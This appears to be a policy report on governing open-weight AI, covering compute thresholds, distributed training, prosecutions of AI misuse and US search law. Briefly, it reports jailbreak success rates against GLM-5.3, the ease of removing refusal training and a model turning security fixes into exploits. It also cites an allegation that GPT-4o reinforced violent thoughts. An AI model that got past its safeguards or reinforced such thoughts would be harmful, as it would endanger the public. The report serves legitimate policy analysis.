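Pre-training is the original large training run. The same formula applies to fine-tuning, which uses far less text. In distillation, a developer copies some of a stronger model's behaviour by collecting its answers and fine-tuning another model to reproduce them. The table applies the formulas to a model with 72.7 billion weights. The amounts of text for fine-tuning and distillation are illustrative, and real projects vary widely.

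| Activity | Tokens | FLOP | Time on one server with eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Almost 5 years |
| Copying behaviour from outputs | 1 billion | 4.4 × 10^20 | 1.6 days |
| Fine-tuning | 100 million | 4.4 × 10^19 | 4 hours |
| Running the model, for one long hacking test | 100 million | 1.5 × 10^19 | 1.3 hours or more |

Pre-training takes about a thousand times as much computation as copying and ten thousand times as much as fine-tuning. Even with a hundred times as much text, copying would use less than 1/200 of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty, one of the strictest published schemes, that would ban fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP. Every activity in the table except pre-training would use at most 1/200 of that limit.

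Fine-tuning and copying are cheap only because someone else has already paid for pre-training. A copy tends to be weaker than the original, especially on tasks that the collected answers did not cover. A small actor is therefore limited much more by the quality of the weights it can download than by the amount of computing power it owns.

Running a model can be enough to do damage. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. At $2 per chip-hour, $1,000 pays for 500 hours on one chip. In that time, a chip running at full speed could do 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/5,500 of the EU threshold.

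Open models are also cheaper to run than the closed models they match. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

### How a fixed threshold loses ground

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation, through better algorithms and better data. If the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor g each year, a result that once took C FLOP will take this much after t years:

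C ÷ g^t

The value of g is uncertain and differs between tasks. At an assumed threefold gain a year, a result that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 after about two years (log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1). The last column of the table assumes the same chips as the earlier calculations, at 40% utilization.

| Years later | FLOP for the same result | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 |
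| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,070 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 360 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 120 |

After five years, a group with just over a hundred chips could achieve a result that was once possible only for a giant company, even if chips got no faster. The fall from 10^26 to 10^25 would take 3.3 years with a twofold gain a year, or 1.4 years with a fivefold gain.

In real models, training compute is already a rough guide to ability. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

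| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

The open-weight models Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 both fall below the EU threshold. Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took 86 times as much computation to train. GPT-4 is above the EU threshold, though few people would now consider its abilities dangerous. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship model when it was released, but its estimated training compute is below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the California and New York laws.

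Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative", and the margins of error on the scores overlap. But even if the estimate for Grok 4 were ten times too high, Kimi K2.5 would still have needed almost nine times less compute than Grok 4. Efficiency may not explain all of the difference. Later developers can study published methods and learn from other companies' models, and their compute totals do not include that help.

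A legislature could lower the threshold every year to keep up. At a threefold annual gain, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 within three years. The rule would then cover firms with about a thousand chips, and within another year or two it would cover the university laboratories that supporters of high thresholds promised to leave alone.

### Training over the internet

In distributed training, machines at different sites exchange compressed updates, and do so less often than chips in a single building. The Covenant-72B project trained a model with 72.7 billion weights this way, using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Its organisers let anyone join or leave the run over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that the model is broadly competitive with conventionally trained models of similar size.

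That total is about 1/20 of the EU threshold and 1/200 of the American ones. A hundred chips in one room could do the same work in about 140 days. The project shows that volunteers can train a respectable model together, though Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is almost 140 times larger.

It also reveals little about secrecy. The organisers recruited strangers and published their results, which a covert group could not do. Such a group would have to buy or rent the machines itself, which would leave the usual commercial records. Spreading the work over several sites also gives a small actor no extra computing power.

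Distributed training is a bigger problem for rules that are applied to one site at a time. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a modelling study from 2026, found that a well-resourced developer could use it to stay below the thresholds for registering computing clusters. Distributed training also weakens Seferis and Fist's method for adding up the parts of a split job, which relies partly on the traffic between those parts. Cloud companies could instead add up everything a customer rents, regardless of traffic, but this would depend even more on recognising when different accounts belong to the same customer.

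### What developers do before release

A company that plans to publish a model's weights has to build in any protection before release. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often undo this training easily. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2 as a few months behind the leading closed models in ability and much further behind in safety.

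In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They published this work through Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so independent tests would be welcome. Safeguards also did little to hinder AISI's tests of earlier open models.

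Moonshot tried to remove Kimi K3.1 Pro's cyberattack skills by taking cyber-related material out of its training data and out of the practice environments where it learns by trial and error, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). In the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. Moonshot said the filtered model was still better at cyberattacks than its predecessor.

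The drop looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack requires ten tasks of this difficulty in a row, and the attacker gets one try at each, the chance of completing all ten falls from 37% (0.905^10) to 12% (0.81^10). Real attackers can often try again, so the drop would probably hinder them less than in this example.

AISI's finding that the filtered model matched Claude Mythos 5 also suggests that filtering had limited benefit. Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general programming ability, and much of hacking is programming. Someone with the weights could train the model on the removed material. The company's test does not measure how much skill that would restore, but the computation needed would be far below any threshold.

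Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing open weights that would raise the absolute limit of cyber capability. Each time a closed model raises that limit, Moonshot can release a more capable open model and still meet that aim. A fixed standard, such as a maximum score on an outside test, would restrict open releases more, but it would also restrict defenders who want to check their own software.

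Governments are starting to take an interest in this stage. InternetUA reports that in October 2026 China proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware, and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws automatically. According to Mozilla, the US government considered a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it.

### Wrong target or early warning

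Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that treating chips as a permanent chokepoint is out of date, because developers now improve their models through more efficient algorithms as well as computing power. The article is about American policy towards China, but the objection applies equally to domestic compute thresholds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* partly agrees. It describes the size of a pre-training run as only "sometimes a proxy for risk", and says agreements may later have to focus on how people adapt and run models.

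The objection is correct for small actors, because no threshold in force applies to someone who downloads a model, fine-tunes it for a few hours and runs it. Chatham House would add controls on who can run powerful models and checks on cloud customers. These could affect someone who needs to rent 19 chips for Kimi, but not someone using a smaller model on a $4,000 desktop.

Thresholds are more useful for the first appearance of a danger. The jump in hacking ability in spring 2026 came from closed models made by two of the largest developers, and open models took months to follow. Efficiency gains are unlikely to reverse that order, because large developers can apply the same improvements to much bigger runs. Defenders can use the months in between. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to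 Fasano and colleagues.

However, that head start came from Anthropic's decision to restrict access. With a threshold, an authority would only have learned that the model existed, though it could have learned this early. The EU requires notice within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP, which may be before training ends, whereas the measured lags are counted from a closed model's public release. If a developer tests a model for two months before release, and open models catch up four to seven months after release, the authority has six to nine months to prepare.

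There is no such warning if a new danger first appears below the threshold. Kimi K2.5, trained with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, came within two points of GPT-5, though it did not lead the field. A specialised model trained with even less compute could plausibly be the first to do something dangerous, which is presumably why Biden's order set a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

Only a few well-known companies publish the most capable open weights, so a government could find them without sensors or inspectors. It could require an independent test before release and still leave most models free to download for private hosting and safety research, which AISI counts among their benefits. At present, test results come after release. AISI published its results on Kimi K3.1 Pro 34 days after the weights came out, when nobody could recall the weights.

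## Case reports: policing the misuse of AI

Compute rules help little once people have a dangerous model's weights on their own computers. If someone uses the model to hurt another person, the police handle it much like any other crime, usually starting from a complaint. Prosecutors have won several convictions this way since 2025, but the known offenders mostly left evidence that had little to do with AI.

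### The usual route of an investigation

After a report from a victim or an online platform, investigators list the account names, phone numbers, web addresses and payment details that the offender used. They then ask the companies behind those accounts for sign-up details, card records and IP addresses. An IP address identifies an internet connection, and the internet provider can usually tell which subscriber was using that address at a given time. With a name and a street address, the police can apply for a search warrant, seize the suspect's devices and search them for images, messages and AI tools.

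Getting a court order is slow, and companies delete old records. While they seek an order, American investigators can require a company to preserve the records it has for 90 days, and they can renew the request.

Platforms report far more child abuse images than victims do, because US law requires online companies to report the material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The center received more than 20 million reports from technology companies in 2024, according to the National Crime Agency's *Child sexual abuse is increasing in severity, complexity and accessibility*. Reports about British suspects go to the National Crime Agency, which leads Britain's work against serious crime. Federal law imposes no such general duty for fraud or threats of violence, so an AI company that notices either can decide whether to call the police.

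### A stalker in Ohio

The Take It Down Act, a US law of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", including those made with AI. Publishing a forgery of an adult is a crime only if the image is not a matter of public concern and the person who posted it intended to cause harm or did cause it. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

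James Strahler, from Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the act. Between December 2024 and June 2025 he harassed at least six women with calls, voicemails and messages that included real and AI-made nude images of them. He sent fake videos of one woman to her co-workers and made abuse images using the faces of local boys, according to the US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*. A town police department and a county sheriff received the first reports, and the case then went to the FBI.

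Federal prosecutors charged Strahler on 23 June 2025, according to the television network A&E. He pleaded guilty in April 2026, and in September a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, as 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports. The case took less than 15 months from charge to sentence.

Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone, but none of them hid who he was. Identifying him was probably not the hard part of the case, because he telephoned his victims, some of whom were former partners, and mentioned their home addresses in his threats.

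The new law also contributed less to the sentence than the headlines suggest. Criminal laws do not apply retroactively, so the publication charge could cover only what he posted in the last few weeks of his campaign. The maximum for publishing a forgery is two years if it shows an adult and three if it shows a child. Most of the 15 years must come from the charges of cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children, which prosecutors could have brought without the act. The act should matter more when someone posts one forged image of a stranger and makes no threats.

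### Suing the websites

Many people who make fake nudes use "nudify" websites, which charge a fee to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude image. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the most visited sites. His office had counted more than 200 million visits to those sites in six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024).

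The case began with two of Chiu's lawyers, both mothers of teenage daughters, rather than with a complaint to the police. They asked to investigate after reading an article about girls whom classmates had targeted, Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026) in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. Victims could hardly have brought such a case themselves, because the images carry no marks linking them to the site that made them. The city sued the sites, so it did not have to trace any particular image.

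The suit relies on state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, image-based abuse and child pornography, and on California's unfair-competition law. The case is civil, so the city does not have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. The city could also sue owners before it knew their names, and it named several of them seven months later in an amended complaint. Some of the companies that register web addresses helped take sites down, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025).

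In May 2025 the court approved a settlement with Briver LLC, which the city had accused of running two of the sites. The company agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again. The ban probably matters more than the penalty, which comes to 0.4 cents per visit if the two sites had average traffic for the group, or about 25 million visits between them in those six months.

By February 2026 the city had served legal papers on eight defendants and settled with two. It expected default judgments, which a court grants when a defendant never responds, against at least three more. Two of those three have names ending in "OÜ", the Estonian term for a limited company, and collecting money from them could be difficult. After 18 months, the city had still not served one defendant.

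Eleven sites had gone offline by then, at least in California. That is a good result for a city law office, and closing sites is much faster than prosecuting each user. But according to the city attorney, the operators built these services on free, open-source models, which they trained further on pornography. Closing a site makes the service harder for teenagers to find, but anyone who already has a copy of the model keeps it.

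### Cases that cross borders

In June 2026 US authorities seized two web addresses, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, in the first such seizure under the Take It Down Act. The sites had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of well-known women, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had told the Americans about the sites. American investigators gathered evidence and sent it to France under the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty. French police opened their own investigation and arrested someone in Nice.

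To get the seizure warrant, investigators only had to show a judge probable cause to believe that the sites were being used for crime, which is far less than a conviction requires. They could therefore take the addresses offline without waiting for a trial. This works against a public website because it needs an address that people can find.

Europol, the European Union's police agency, supported Operation Cumberland, a larger operation against AI-made images of child abuse. In November 2024 Danish police arrested a man who ran an online platform for images he had made with AI. Users made a token payment and received a password. By the end of February 2025, police from 19 countries had identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests, most of them on one day. Europol said that the lack of national laws on AI-made abuse images had made the case especially hard.

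The payments and passwords presumably helped investigators identify the users. An offender who distributes images to hundreds of people must keep some way of reaching them, and any of them might be caught. Someone who makes the same images but shows them to nobody creates no record of recipients.

### Fraud with a copied voice

David Sanchez of Port St. Lucie, Florida, posed as the online streamer N3ON and as the streamer's representative. He persuaded the organisers of a cryptocurrency project that N3ON would promote it, and they sent him about $260,000. To convince them, he created fake accounts, signed agreements in the streamer's name and sent an AI-generated voice recording, according to the US Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026).

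Sanchez pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft, and in November 2026 a judge sentenced him to 47 months in prison. Neither offence requires the use of AI. Aggravated identity theft carries a fixed two years on top of any other sentence, which leaves 23 months for the laundering.

The announcement does not explain how investigators identified him. He turned much of the cryptocurrency into dollars, which people usually do through an exchange that has checked their identity, so investigators may well have traced him through the money. The voice recording would have been a poor lead, since a copied voice sounds like the person it was copied from.

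Prosecutors have also charged a supplier of such tools, a Ukrainian developer who ran OnlyFake, a website that used AI to make false identity documents. A Manhattan judge decided that the year he had already spent in jail was enough punishment, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

| Case | Who acted | Main legal basis | What led to the suspect | Result |
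|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strahler | Local police, then the FBI | Cyberstalking and obscenity laws, Take It Down Act | Reports to local police | 15 years, less than 15 months after charges |
| Nudify websites | San Francisco's city attorney | Unfair-competition and image-abuse laws | The sites were public; owners named after seven months | 11 sites offline and two settlements after 18 months |
| CFAKE | US and French authorities | Take It Down Act; French criminal law | A tip from Italian police | Two web addresses seized, one arrest |
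| Operation Cumberland | Danish police, with Europol | National laws on child abuse images | A platform with paying users | 25 arrests by February 2025 |
| Sanchez | Federal prosecutors | Money laundering, identity theft | Not announced | 47 months |

These cases are a poor sample of all misuse because prosecutors announce convictions, and they can convict only the people they find. An offender nobody identified would not appear in the table, however much harm that person did.

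### When the model runs on the suspect's own machine

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no records with an AI company, so investigators lack the account data they would normally use to identify that person.

| Evidence | Model on an AI company's servers | Nudify website | Model on the suspect's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to the model | The company can log them | The operator may have logs, if police can find the operator | Only on the computer, if the owner kept them |
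| Payment for the model | Subscription records | Often a fee or subscription | None |
| Who could alert the police | The company or a victim | A victim, a journalist or a city lawyer | A victim, or someone who sees the results |
| What a device search could find | Images, messages and account details | Images and signs of visits to the site | The model and perhaps everything made with it |

The police are at the greatest disadvantage at the start of an investigation. Once they have the right computer, a model on its disk could be very good evidence, because the requests and the results may be stored together. In Utah, a judge sentenced a man to 60 months after police found digitally altered child abuse images on his phone, according to the US Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026). A conviction for possessing images does not require identifying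 the model that made them.

Whether the police can identify an offender depends on the crime. A fraudster has to contact victims and receive money, and a stalker makes contact by definition. Someone who makes abuse images at home and keeps them may do neither. Even when such images circulate, they are hard to trace to their maker because they lack identifying marks. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that experts warn these prosecutions are becoming more difficult.

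A hacking victim's network may contain traces of the attack, which investigators can follow without knowing whether AI was involved. But when Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 write working attacks on Firefox, there was no victim yet. A company hosting the model might notice a customer doing the same thing, but if someone did it on a private machine, nobody else could notice.

Customer checks on rented chips would restore some of the evidence, because a cloud company would have the name and payment details of an attacker who rented them, but not a record of the requests.

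### What OpenAI saw before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A hosted model has the advantage that its owner may see signs of a crime before it happens. The owner then has to recognise those signs and tell someone. In 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, recognised such signs but did not tell anyone.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. Another 27 people were wounded, according to the B.C. government (2026). Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account. According to one of the later lawsuits, the system flagged it for "gun violence activity and planning".

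OpenAI's vice president of global policy described what happened next in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O’Leary, 2026). Human reviewers found that the user had broken the company's rules, and OpenAI closed the account. The reviewers also considered whether to tell the police, but they saw no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral, so OpenAI did not contact them.

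After OpenAI closed the user's first account, the police did not know there was anyone to watch, and the user opened a second account on ChatGPT. OpenAI's system for recognising people it has banned missed the new account, and the company found it only after the attacker's name became public.

OpenAI had loosened its criteria before the letter. Reviewers no longer expect a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. These changes are sensible, but they are company policy, and OpenAI could reverse them.

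People still disagree about who decided not to alert the police. Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* cites a press report, which it had not verified, that employees were alarmed by the messages and debated calling the police. Thirty people who were at the school sued in September 2026, after families filed seven suits in April. According to Bond (2026), *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, the new complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI calls this false and denies that public relations played any part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police.

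Plaintiffs in the April suits also object to the product itself. One complaint alleges that OpenAI built its GPT-4o model to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate" violent thoughts, according to Michigan Public (2026). If a court agreed, the company could be liable even if its referral decision was reasonable.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, arguing that one telephone call to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That may be true, but it is hard to prove. The police would have had eight months to act, but what they could have done depends on the content of the messages and what else they knew about the user.

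The province has not seen the messages. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share them with her government, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce certain documents for a separate investigation, and in October OpenAI asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). O'Leary says the company gave the second account to the police, so the dispute is over other authorities' access. Still, an official body can take many months to obtain records, even when it knows which company holds them.

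American states have also started to act against OpenAI. In June 2026 Florida sued the company and Altman, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children, without warning of its dangers. Bond describes the suit as the first by a state against OpenAI. Florida's attorney general is also criminally investigating the company over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, whose accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. The state did not have to find a hidden suspect in either case, or in California's suit over the Hugging Face intrusion.

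### Whether companies should have to tell the police

Canada's federal government responded in June 2026 with Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The text before Parliament would require a chatbot company to publish its criteria, "if any", for telling the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person, and to disclose how many times it had told them. The bill does not require the company to report a dangerous user, and a company without any criteria could apparently comply by saying that it has none.

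The bill does require the chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. This could help someone in distress, but someone determined to carry out an attack could ignore it, and the police would still not know about the threat.

The bill would require social media companies that take down content inciting violence to keep it for a year in case investigators need it. Its chatbot provisions contain no similar duty, although a chatbot's records may be the only evidence of what a user was planning.

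Fines under Bill C-34 could reach C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, with higher criminal fines for the worst violations. But in *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*, the law firm DLA Piper expects the bill to take years to come into force. According to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*, the new regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police. That guidance might make up for some of what the bill leaves out.

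In a statement from the B.C. government (2026), Sharma welcomed the bill but said it fell short of the clear national reporting threshold that British Columbia had asked for. In September she also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at safety systems are those who profit from them. His point is strongest where a referral would embarrass the company, since nobody outside would know that it had decided against making one.

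The case against a strict duty to report is that it would change the role of an AI company. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, prefers voluntary standards that companies would develop with government, the police and health professionals. Millions of people tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and some would stop if they thought a police officer might read them. They might include people whom a crisis service could have helped.

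The number of false alarms is a more practical problem. In a hypothetical example, a company's software flags 100,000 users a year for violent messages, and ten of them would go on to attack someone. Under strict criteria, reviewers refer half of the dangerous users and 0.1% of the others. Under looser criteria, they refer 90% of the dangerous users and 1% of the others.

| | Strict criteria | Looser criteria |
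|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users referred | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Other users referred | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of referrals that concern a dangerous user | 4.8% | 0.9% |

The looser criteria would find four more attackers but require 900 extra police inquiries, which most people would accept. However, more than 99% of the people referred would be harmless, and officers might start to treat referrals as routine. If the law penalized companies only for failing to report, they would have an incentive to loosen their criteria even further. Banks have the same incentive when filing suspicious-activity reports, and investigators follow up few of those.

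Requiring companies to keep the records of users they ban for planning violence would take no police time. It would let investigators review a banned user's records once they had another reason to worry about that person, such as a call from a relative or a school, though it would not have prevented the shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

### How much the police can handle

Britain's figures on child abuse give some idea of the workload. The National Crime Agency receives about 1,700 reports a week from the American clearing house, and the agency and police forces arrest about 1,000 suspects a month:

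1,700 × 52 ÷ 12 ≈ 7,400 reports a month

There were about seven reports for every arrest. Several reports can concern one person and some arrests start from other leads, so the ratio does not show what share of suspects escape arrest. In one week in January 2026, officers arrested 252 people and prosecutors charged 118 of them. The agency names AI image generators among the causes of the growing threat, but its figures do not separate AI cases from the rest.

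*AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025), a review for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, examined whether the police were ready for more crime involving AI. Burton and his colleagues interviewed people in government, industry and law enforcement over four months. They found that criminals' use of AI was at an early stage but accelerating, especially in fraud, phishing, romance scams and child abuse images, and concluded that British police did not have the tools to deal with it.

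Their main recommendation was an AI Crime Taskforce inside the National Crime Agency. It would collect data from every police force on how criminals use AI, work with companies to make misuse harder, and bring AI tools into police work faster. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* adds that police intelligence should shape the tests that developers run on their models. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out what officers lack, but not how much AI crime there is. A central record of cases would fill that gap, which makes it the most valuable part of the proposal.

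Nearly a year later, the National Crime Agency described its progress in tackling child abuse as better sharing of intelligence, specialist support for investigators and a secure data platform that forces would receive over the next 12 months. It did not mention an AI taskforce. It also called on Ofcom, the communications regulator, to use its powers more against companies that break the Online Safety Act. The agency's view that arrests alone will not be enough seems right, given how many reports it receives.

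Examining devices is a separate bottleneck. In 2022 the police inspectorate for England and Wales found more than 25,000 devices waiting for examination. A small imbalance can create such a queue, since a laboratory that receives 110 devices a month and can examine 100 will have 120 more waiting after a year. AI also makes each device slower to examine. Software flagged some 2,400 images and videos on Strahler's phone, and in such a case somebody has to work out which ones show a real child who may need help.

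American police have had trouble even earlier in the process. In a 2018 survey by the think tank CSIS, officers reported difficulties with digital evidence in about a third of their cases. The problem they named most often was finding out which company held the evidence. AI adds to the number of companies that might hold it, as Strahler's two dozen platforms show, and a small police department cannot know the right contact at each one.

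Specialist units that serve many departments are one answer. Officials from a Maryland task force on AI and synthetic media joined in announcing Strahler's plea, although the case was in Ohio. New York's new AI unit could play a similar role. A local detective still needs to recognise that a case involves AI and preserve the evidence quickly, but can leave the rest to specialists who handle such cases every week.

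### What the counts can show

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child abuse images online and has them removed. It counted 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, about 265 times as many. Better searching alone is very unlikely to explain such a large increase, which fits with the improvement in video generators over the same period.

The year's total of 3,440 videos does not show how many people made them. One person with a suitable model could make thousands, and one newly discovered forum could account for a large part of the total. The police would need thousands of investigations if 3,440 people had made one video each, but a single operation like Cumberland might stop most of the supply if ten people had made them all.

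The count also depends on where analysts look and whether they can tell an AI video from a real one. As generators improve, analysts may record some AI videos as real, which would make the total too low.

Surveys of victims suggest a very different scale. In research for UNICEF, 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported that someone had made a sexual deepfake of them, according to Mantzarlis. Most of those images would never reach the Internet Watch Foundation, because classmates share them in private messages. Surveys also miss some images, because a child cannot report one she has never seen. Neither surveys nor the foundation can count images that never leave the computer they were made on.

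## Court rulings and statutes: limits on searches, speech rules and jurisdiction

Investigators need legal authority to look for a model on a private computer or to inspect a hidden training site. In the United States, the main limit is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which bans unreasonable searches by the government. A court first decides whether the officers' actions counted as a search. If they did, the officers usually needed a warrant, which a judge issues only on probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime in a particular place.

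Probable cause is hard to establish in hidden-training cases because most training is legal. A judge cannot issue a criminal warrant to look for a training run, however large, if the run breaks no criminal law. Police would need evidence of a crime, such as chip smuggling, theft of model weights or fraud.

### Heat from a house or a warehouse

In January 1992, federal agents in a car outside Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon pointed a thermal imager at it. Part of the roof and one wall were warmer than the rest, which suggested that lamps for growing marijuana were on inside. The agents used the image, tips and utility bills to get a warrant, and found more than 100 plants.

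In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that taking a thermal image of a home was a search. The rule covers any device "not in general public use" that reveals details of a home that officers could otherwise learn only by going in. Such a search is presumed unreasonable without a warrant.

A house could hold a server with eight H100 chips, which draws about 9.6 kilowatts, as much as nine average American homes. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, so a thermal camera might well detect it, but police would need a warrant to use one. They could argue that no warrant is needed because thermal cameras are now in "general public use", since anyone can buy one for a phone. However, a later appeals court ruling weakens that argument by reading the phrase to mean technology that the public can easily get and routinely uses.

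A warehouse has less protection than a home. In Kyllo, the US Supreme Court said that an industrial complex the government had photographed from the air in an earlier case did not share the "sanctity of the home". So American police could probably fly a heat-sensing drone over an industrial unit, as West Midlands Police did in Sandwell, but not over a house. Canada's Supreme Court took a different view of homes in 2004, when it ruled that police had not violated a suspect's rights by using thermal imaging on his property.

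Businesses are also protected against physical searches, including searches of their warehouses. But since 1967 the Supreme Court has let safety inspectors enter with an administrative warrant, which requires a reasonable inspection plan instead of evidence against a particular building. If a legislature gave inspectors the power to count chips, the random sampling in Shavit's scheme should fit this rule well, because it singles nobody out.

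Inspectors can enter without a warrant only in a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms and mining. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to add hotels to the list. It struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because the rule gave them no chance to contest the demand before a neutral official first. A city that ordered data centres to show police their customer lists on demand would probably lose in court for the same reason.

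### Electricity records

Electricity use can reveal more about activity in a home than heat can. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit considered an Illinois city whose public utility recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes and kept the readings for up to three years. Residents could not opt out. Each type of appliance draws power in its own pattern, so the readings can show when people are at home, asleep or cooking.

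The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that collecting the readings was a search but was reasonable without a warrant. The power company's staff collected them to run the grid, and the city had promised not to give them to police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that they might rule differently if a city took readings more often or gave police easier access.

Both warnings could apply to monitoring homes for AI training. The building meter that Kimpson and colleagues designed needs at least two readings a second, or 1,800 in the time that Naperville took one, and its whole purpose would be to find people breaking a rule. The same meter would be much easier to defend on a warehouse or data centre, because the ruling relies heavily on the privacy of the home. Kerr (2018) adds in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes* that the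 ruling may apply only until smart meters are in general public use.

Traditional monthly totals have less protection. In 2011 another federal appeals court let police obtain them from a power company without a warrant. A monthly total is often enough for detection, since the eight-chip server would add about 6,900 kWh to a household's normal use of about 800.

For more than a decade, police in Sacramento, California, asked the public power company to search its records for homes that might be growing cannabis. According to EFF, the digital-rights group whose lawyers challenged the programme in court, the company searched the records of all 650,000 customers several times a year and gave police more than 33,000 tips. Some of the searches used hourly readings of electricity use.

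A state judge ordered an end to the programme. California's privacy law lets power companies disclose customers' usage only in narrow circumstances, and the judge ruled that regular requests for data on whole postcodes, with no report of a crime, were not an "ongoing investigation". The judge dismissed a separate claim under the state constitution. EFF disagrees with the dismissal, arguing that the company was searching detailed data on behalf of the police.

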